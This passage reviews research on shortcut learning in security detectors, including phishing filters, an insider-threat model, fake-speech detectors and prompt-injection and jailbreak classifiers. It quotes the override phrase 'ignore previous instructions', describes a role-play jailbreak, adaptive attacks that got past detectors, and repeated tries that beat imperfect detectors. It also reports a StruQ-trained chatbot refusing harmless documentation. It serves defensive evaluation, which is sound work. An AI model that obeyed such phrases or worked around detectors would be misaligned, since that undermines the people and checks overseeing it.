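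Models trained on the data with planted tokens were right at least 99.7% of the time on test examples where those tokens determined the label. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the first group must have been using the tokens. On ordinary test examples, the planted shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, too little for a normal evaluation to reveal it.

A good explanation method should have ranked the planted tokens first. Some of the most popular methods, in commonly used settings, did poorly even with simple shortcuts. One method that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well on BERT. Details such as whether a method starts from the model's raw score or its probability could make a large difference. An auditor can repeat this test by planting a token in a copy of the training data, training the detector on that copy, and keeping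 only the explanation methods that find the token.

In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in images, including a slight change of colour, a distortion at the edges and a faint pattern like one from a faulty camera sensor. They trained networks to classify chest X-rays with and without these changes and compared the networks' explanations. Two networks trained in the same way also produce somewhat different explanations, so they included a second clean network as a control. The table shows how far each network's explanations differed from the first clean network's, for three of the four explanation methods they tried.

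| Network trained with | Accuracy on clean images | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut (control) | 93.7% | 7.5 | 24.8 | 0.7 |
| Colour change | 34.1% | 8.4 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| Edge distortion | 35.0% | 8.1 | 25.0 | 0.8 |
| Sensor pattern | 33.7% | 15.9 | 40.2 | 2.6 |

All three shortcuts reduced accuracy on clean images to about the level of guessing among three classes, but only the sensor pattern clearly changed the explanations. With the colour and edge shortcuts, the explanations differed from the clean network's by hardly more than the control's did. According to the paper's summary, simple shortcuts are hard to detect this way, while according to its conclusion, explanations can indicate them. The results support the first statement for the colour and edge shortcuts and the second for the sensor pattern.

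In both experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted, and Müller and colleagues also had a clean network for comparison. An auditor usually has neither advantage. An auditor who sees "schedule" highlighted in a legitimate email may find it reasonable, unless they already know that the benign mail came from an office and the phishing from one man's inbox.

An example from Fomin's study shows how hard explanations can be to interpret. The prompt is a jailbreak in plain English that asks the chatbot to play an AI from a parallel universe. The two features that contributed most to the detector's correct verdict seem sensible, with descriptions that refer to toxic role-play and harmful AI responses. But the third feature's description refers to non-English or encoded text. That description may be wrong, because it only summarizes the examples that activate the feature most. Or the feature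 may count toward an attack verdict because of Yanismiraoui, a collection of multilingual jailbreaks that contains only attacks.

Fomin suggests multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention, so that features tied to one dataset rank lower. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether people find more shortcuts with the new rankings than with the old ones.

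### Holding out users and dates

Many security teams have data only from their own organisation, so they can't leave out a dataset. Google's insider-threat detector, Facade, has a check for this situation. Kantchelian and colleagues train it without examples of attacks. They pair each real action, such as opening a document, with the context of the employee who took it, including their role, team and meetings. They then create false pairs by attaching one employee's action to another's context, and Facade learns to tell real pairs from false ones. In use, Facade gives a high score to an action that fits its employee's context badly.

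This training method creates its own shortcut if both the action and the context identify the employee, for example through a login cookie in one and a username in the other. The model can then match the identifiers without learning anything about normal behaviour. It would separate real pairs from false ones perfectly, but it would also give every real access the lowest possible score, including a theft, because the thief's action and context come from the same person. Matching timestamps in the action and context could have the same effect.

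To look for such shortcuts, the team tests the model only on events that happen after the last training event. The team also chooses half of the users and resources at random, removes every event that involves them from the training data, and limits the test to events that involve at least one of them. A model that has memorised which cookie belongs to which employee does badly on this test.

Kantchelian and colleagues say this has worked well in their experience, but they give no figures and claim only that it detects some shortcuts. The split may well miss a rule that compares the two sides directly, such as checking whether two timestamps match, because that works just as well for new employees and later dates. Simulated attacks are a better test for that kind of rule, because a model that scores every real access as normal would miss all of them. Google also evaluated Facade with simulated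 attacks.

The same kind of split would suit network data, where Yu and colleagues have already held out whole computers, though not dates as well.

### Working from scores alone

*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that treats the detector as a black box that turns inputs into scores. The paper applies the framework in two parts to fake-speech detectors.

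The first part involves altering the training data and retraining the detector to see which properties it readily uses as a shortcut. When noise was added to only one class of recordings in both training and testing, a neural detector called AASIST had an equal error rate of at most 0.22%. When the noise was switched to the other class in the test, the rate rose above 99.8%, so the detector was wrong about nearly every recording. The detector relied much less on changes in loudness, with an error rate between 7.8% and 9.9% after the same switch.

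The second part needs no retraining. The auditor measures one property that should not affect the verdict, such as the proportion of silence, and calculates how strongly it points to one class in the training data:

ℓ = log [p(property | real) / p(property | fake)]

A value of 0 means that the property is equally typical of both classes. The auditor then fits a simple model of the detector's scores:

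score = μ + d·y + β·ℓ + speaker effect + attack effect + error

Here y is 1 for a real voice and 0 for a fake, so d is the average difference in score between the classes, and β measures how much the score varies with the suspect property after accounting for the true class. Sahidullah and colleagues fitted β separately for each class. For AASIST and real voices, β was 3.89 for silence and −0.18 for noise level, while d was 7.63 in the silence model. Silence was therefore far more strongly linked to the scores than noise was.

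For fake voices, however, β for silence was −1.49. If the detector had simply treated a certain amount of silence as a sign of a real voice, fakes with that amount should have scored higher, but they scored lower. The researchers read the size of the coefficients as evidence of influence, but the negative sign suggests a more complicated effect.

The same calculation would work for an email filter, with message length or the share of capital letters in place of silence. It needs only the filter's scores and some labelled messages, so a customer could run it on a commercial product, using their own mail to estimate ℓ. The result is only a correlation, though. Long phishing emails may get higher scores because they contain more evidence of phishing, and a paired test would be needed to tell whether that or length itself raises the score.

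### What a detector can pass and still get wrong

Even if 300 paired messages produce no changed verdicts, the token could still change up to about 1% of verdicts in general, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a phisher who sends 100,000 emails, that could mean up to about 1,000 extra deliveries.

Datasets that look separate may share the same patterns. Fomin points out that LODO understates the performance drop in live use when the datasets were built by similar methods, and that it can understate or overstate the drop when none of them resembles live traffic. For example, if every benign dataset consisted of questions to a chatbot, leaving one out would not show how the detector treats a database record.

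None of these tests includes an attacker who adapts. Fomin states that a small LODO gap does not show how well a detector resists attackers who study it and adapt, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. LODO and paired tests measure a detector's average performance on messages chosen in advance, while an attacker can keep trying until something works. If a detector catches 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

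## When is a suspect token a real signal, and does removing it help?

A company name such as "enron" is easy to identify as a shortcut, because nothing about phishing explains why it should mark honest mail. Other suspect tokens appear in attacks because of how the attacks work. Injected text often contains "ignore previous instructions" because the attacker wants a chatbot to do that. Someone guessing passwords for a remote login service has to send traffic to that service's port. Phishers write "click here" and stress urgency because they need people to act before they think.

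All three also occur in harmless input. Administrators use the login port every day, and shops send urgent emails about sales. Li and Zhao found that a chatbot trained with StruQ refused documentation on how to ignore whitespace differences when comparing versions of a file. Removing such tokens can also make models miss attacks. In the CyberFlowIoT-GICAP data, models detected no DNS beaconing without the addresses, ports and protocol fields.

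### Should a single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues argue that it should not, at least in a task meant to test understanding of language. Their premise is that people understand a sentence by combining many pieces, each of which reveals little on its own. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In a dataset that tests this competence, each word should therefore appear equally often with every label. With K labels, that means

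P(y | t) = 1/K

for every token t and label y. Where this fails, a model can be right without having understood anything.

They concede that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. The operator of a phishing filter has a similar goal, but phishers, unlike film reviewers, change their vocabulary to fool classifiers.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the rule doesn't distinguish between two properties. A token is informative if seeing it changes the probability of a label. The label is invariant to a token if swapping only that token for another never changes the correct label.

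Eisenstein illustrates this with invented restaurant reviews, half about pizza and half about sushi, whose writers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the tendency:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" helps predict sentiment. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" doesn't make the review any less positive. Among diners who prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a classifier that relied on "pizza" would usually be wrong.

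A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose half the sentences in both good and bad reviews contain a negation. "Delicious" then appears as often in bad reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in good ones, so the word alone doesn't indicate whether a review is good. But replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that we can't identify the harmful correlations from counts without knowledge of the subject, because nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree.

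Many features fall between "pizza" and a word that decides the label by itself. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that language tasks often involve features that the label depends on but that don't determine it alone. The three hard cases involve such features, so training a model to ignore them completely would be a mistake.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right way to train for invariance depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Security data can involve both directions. A phisher decides to deceive and then writes the email, while an annotator reads a prompt and then decides whether it is harmful. A remedy that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

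*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that a dataset could obey Gardner and colleagues' rule and still contain shortcuts. In its toy example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each one again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn.

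Schwartz and Stanovsky also object to the aim of balancing. People assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless they hear otherwise, and a model needs defaults like this because most text leaves a lot unsaid. Balancing such associations away would remove real knowledge. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise, but they don't think it can remove all of them.

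This objection is weaker if developers balance attack and benign examples within each source instead of for each word. An archive's name then no longer predicts the class, but words that are more common in attacks within each source still do.

### Judging a token in security data

To decide whether to keep a token, you can ask whether something about the attack explains its presence, whether it tracks the class across data sources, and what an attacker would lose by leaving it out. The table applies these questions to the hard cases and to one obvious artefact.

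| Token | Link to the attack | Across sources | Cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | Tells the model to abandon its task | Common in attack data, perhaps partly because people reuse templates | Almost none |
| Port of a login service | Traffic must reach the service | Holds wherever servers use the standard port | High, because the target's owner chooses the port |
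| Urgent "click here" | The victim has to act | Common in phishing, but also in marketing | Low for the words, high for the request |
| "monkey.org" | None | Marks only Nazario's archive | None |

An explanation alone is weak evidence that a token is a real signal, because people can think of one for almost anything. PHISHREV+ gives a plausible reason why phishing addresses lack "www", but the popular sites in its data may account for much of the difference. Comparing data from different sources is a useful check on such explanations.

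The injection phrase is a reasonable clue but a poor basis for classifying text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) counts text as an injection if it asks an AI agent to do something other than what its user requested. By that definition, an instruction to send money to a stranger's account is an attack with or without the phrase, and a harmless notice is still harmless when it is formatted like an attack. Because the label depends on the request, an attacker can easily change the surrounding wording without changing the label.

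The attacker has little choice of login port, so the feature is hard to evade. A detector should keep it but combine it with other evidence, such as many failed logins in a short time. The source port is much less reliable because the attacker's machine sets it.

A phisher can easily replace "click here" with a button, a QR code or a phone number, but would find it much harder to stop asking the victim to do anything. A feature that captures the request itself, such as a link to a login page on a domain unrelated to the supposed sender, would keep working through more changes of wording.

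Whether a token should count towards a benign verdict depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to add. Adding "enron" to an email takes no effort, so a filter should not treat the word as evidence that the email is benign, even if the two were associated in every archive.

### Why deletion leaves substitutes

Suppose a developer decides that the header value in the earlier example is an artefact and deletes it. Archive A adds this value to all its messages (450 attacks and 19 benign), while archive B supplies the other 50 attacks and 9,481 benign messages. Deleting the value doesn't remove archive A's other traces. Say an unusual date format and an unusual line length each occur in 90% of A's messages and 1% of B's, independently of each other within each archive.

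| What the detector looks for | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The header value, before deletion | 450 | 19 | 90% | 96% |
| The date format alone | about 405 | about 112 | 81% | 78% |
| Both remaining traces together | about 365 | about 16 | 73% | 96% |

Two imperfect traces restore the precision of the deleted token and most of its recall. A model with thousands of words available could do better still. What deletion takes away is only the information that the token T adds to the remaining features X:

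I(T; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, T)

If the other features already identify the archive, the token adds almost no information. Deleting it then hardly changes the score and leaves the shortcut in place. A stable score after deletion could therefore mean either that the model never needed the token or that it found substitutes.

The results from prompt-attack detectors fit this pattern. When Li and colleagues removed the attack-like words from harmless prompts, the Deepset detector still flagged almost as many, so other cues must have been enough to trigger it. When Fomin removed 14 shortcut features, average AUC barely changed, although AUC rose by 2.8 points on the Deepset dataset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav.

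Paraphrasing the training text removes more of its exact wording than deleting one token does. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* tested this defence against single tokens that researchers had planted in fine-tuning data, and found that it worked only against the easier cases. Paraphrasing is also unlikely to remove a difference in topic or length between two archives.

### Subtracting the effect of keywords

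Tasawong and colleagues tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys much of its meaning but keeps its keywords. They ran WildGuard on the shuffled copy and subtracted part of the result from the original score:

corrected score = f(X) − αλ f(shuffled X)

Here f(X) is the model's score for prompt X, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of suspect keywords in the prompt. The table shows the effect of correcting for words associated with the harmful label, averaged over six benchmarks. The last two columns convert the averages into counts for an imaginary test set with 1,000 harmful prompts.

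| Strength α | Recall | Precision | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.6% | 69.2% | 64 | 417 |
| 0.2 | 93.0% | 70.4% | 70 | 391 |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 78 | 368 |
| 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 91 | 341 |
| 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 109 | 315 |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 137 | 288 |

A mild correction is a fairly good trade-off. At a strength of 0.4, it avoids about 49 false alarms but adds 14 misses. Going from there to full strength avoids another 80 false alarms but adds 59 more misses. Correcting for words associated with the safe label had the opposite effect, raising recall to 95.0% and cutting precision to 65.1% at full strength.

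Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the correction also loses correct verdicts that the keywords had made possible. One reason may be that words like "build", "bomb" and "home" suggest harm in any order, so shuffled text still contains real evidence, and the method subtracts some of it along with the shortcut. Raising WildGuard's threshold would also trade recall for precision, and it isn't clear from the averages whether the correction is any better than that.

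Changing the threshold can't fix every detector. Shire and Kim found that one fine-tuned detector gave 32.1% of their difficult harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less. Moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore change the verdict on at most about 5% of these prompts.

### Removing traces of the datasets

Fomin tried seven remedies aimed at whole datasets instead of chosen words. Six used the Llama-based detector and one the Gemma-based detector. The table shows how each changed accuracy, weighted by dataset size, in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing.

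| Remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train a network to detect attacks while hiding the dataset's identity | +0.4 |
| Balance the classes | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give all datasets equal weight | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

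These changes are much smaller than the gaps between same-source and LODO accuracy, which exceeded 16 points on four of the six datasets with official test sets. Fomin tuned the remedies reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist. The network trained to hide the dataset's identity was unstable, gaining 13 points on BIPIA and losing 9 on Mosscap.

Reweighting the datasets was unlikely to help much, because it doesn't change the share of attacks within each one. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so no weighting can balance the classes within them. Dropping those 11 would allow each remaining dataset to be balanced, but it would also remove about 61% of the prompts.

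Removing the directions that identify the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Each prompt's activations form a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Fomin found the 16 directions in this space that best separated the datasets and removed the data's variation along them. Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the choice of directions.

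The likely reason is that these directions also carry information about attacks. They contained 9.2% of the length of the attack detector's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Such overlap is natural when a dataset contains only one kind of attack, because the attack itself helps identify the dataset. The effects ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a collection of injections hidden in tool outputs.

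### Adding harmless text that contains the suspect words

Developers can add harmless training examples that contain a suspect token instead of removing the token. Li and Liu used this approach to build InjecGuard. They first trained a detector on 20 public datasets plus 435 generated attacks in formats such as CSV files and web pages. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any flag was a sign of bias. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless prompts, each containing one to three of the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with these prompts included.

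| Training | NotInject prompts passed | Other benign prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With the generated attacks | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With harmless prompts too, continuing the earlier training | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| With harmless prompts too, trained from scratch | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Training on the generated attacks made the detector catch more attacks but also flag more harmless NotInject prompts, possibly because the attacks were added without harmless files in the same formats. Adding the new harmless prompts more than reversed this increase in false alarms, but only when training started over, since further training of the existing model removed little of its bias. Li and Liu also tried an existing remedy for shortcuts in place of the harmless prompts. With it, the detector let through 86.7% of the NotInject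 prompts, almost as many as with the harmless prompts, but caught only 65.5% of attacks.

The NotInject result probably overstates how well the method works. GPT-4o mini wrote both the new training prompts and NotInject itself, from the same instructions, so NotInject is close to a test on data from the same source as the detector's new training data. The share of prompts the detector let through rose by 23 points on NotInject but by only 4.4 points on other benign prompts.

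Later tests of InjecGuard, since renamed PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, *PIGuard*, 2025), gave mixed results. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) reports that it had a false positive rate of 2.4% in one comparison, where several other detectors exceeded 70%. But in Liu's tests, described earlier, it wrongly flagged nearly a third of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, while the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6%.

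### Matching attacks with harmless twins

Kale and Vishwanath matched harmless examples to attacks much more closely. Their detectors are linear classifiers applied to the activations of a language model agent right after it processes a tool output. Developers usually train such detectors only on recordings of attacked tasks, using the moments without injected text as the harmless examples. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer, so a classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen in training.

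The researchers added recordings of the same tasks without an attack, so that each attack has a clean match from the same point in the conversation. They also added look-alikes, which keep the formatting but replace the attacker's request with a harmless notice, and included the attacker's request as plain text. For each language model, the data included roughly 450 to 580 attacks with matched versions and more than 12,000 ordinary harmless examples.

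The table compares the same type of classifier before and after these additions. It gives the median share of inputs flagged across six language models at the default threshold.

| Input | Familiar applications: before / after | New applications: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% / 17% | 39% / 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 95% / 11% | 81% / 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81% / 33% | 58% / 15% |
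| Attack in plain text | 97% / 96% | 89% / 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply and the detector still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks. This is the best evidence so far that changing the data can weaken a shortcut without much loss of detection. In new applications, false alarms also fell, but so did detection. How much this matters depends on the threshold. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the new data raised the share of successful attacks caught from 69% to 82%. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set thresholds using the new application's own harmless traffic, a conventional detector caught 87% and theirs caught 74%.

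Clean examples reduced false alarms more when they were closely matched. In a separate comparison in familiar applications, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding only twins left the formatting shortcut almost unchanged, with 89% of look-alikes still flagged. Adding only look-alikes reduced that figure to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Adding both left 9% of look-alikes and 16% of twins flagged.

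The benefit extended only partly to formats that had no look-alikes in the training data. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other attack templates, the detector still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. AgentDojo, the only benchmark they used, also reuses the attacker's bank account and email address within an application. The detector may therefore catch some attacks in familiar applications by recognising those strings, and training on look-alikes can't correct this because they don't contain them.

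The same data cut a simple word-frequency filter's false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4% in familiar applications. But the filter's training threshold transferred badly to new applications. It caught 38% of successful attacks there with that threshold, and 87% with one set on the new application's traffic.

Matched data can create a shortcut if it covers only one class. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes training a safeguard model on harmful requests reworded to be less and less direct. Because all the indirect text was labeled unsafe, the model learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests reworded in the same way reduced the false alarm rate on indirect harmless text to 1.1%, while the model still caught 89% of one set of harmful requests.

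That model also flagged 9% of harmless requests containing words associated with harm, up from 0.4% before training. One attempt to fix this by adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones made the model ignore that style of writing altogether, and its recall on the same harmful requests fell to 4%.
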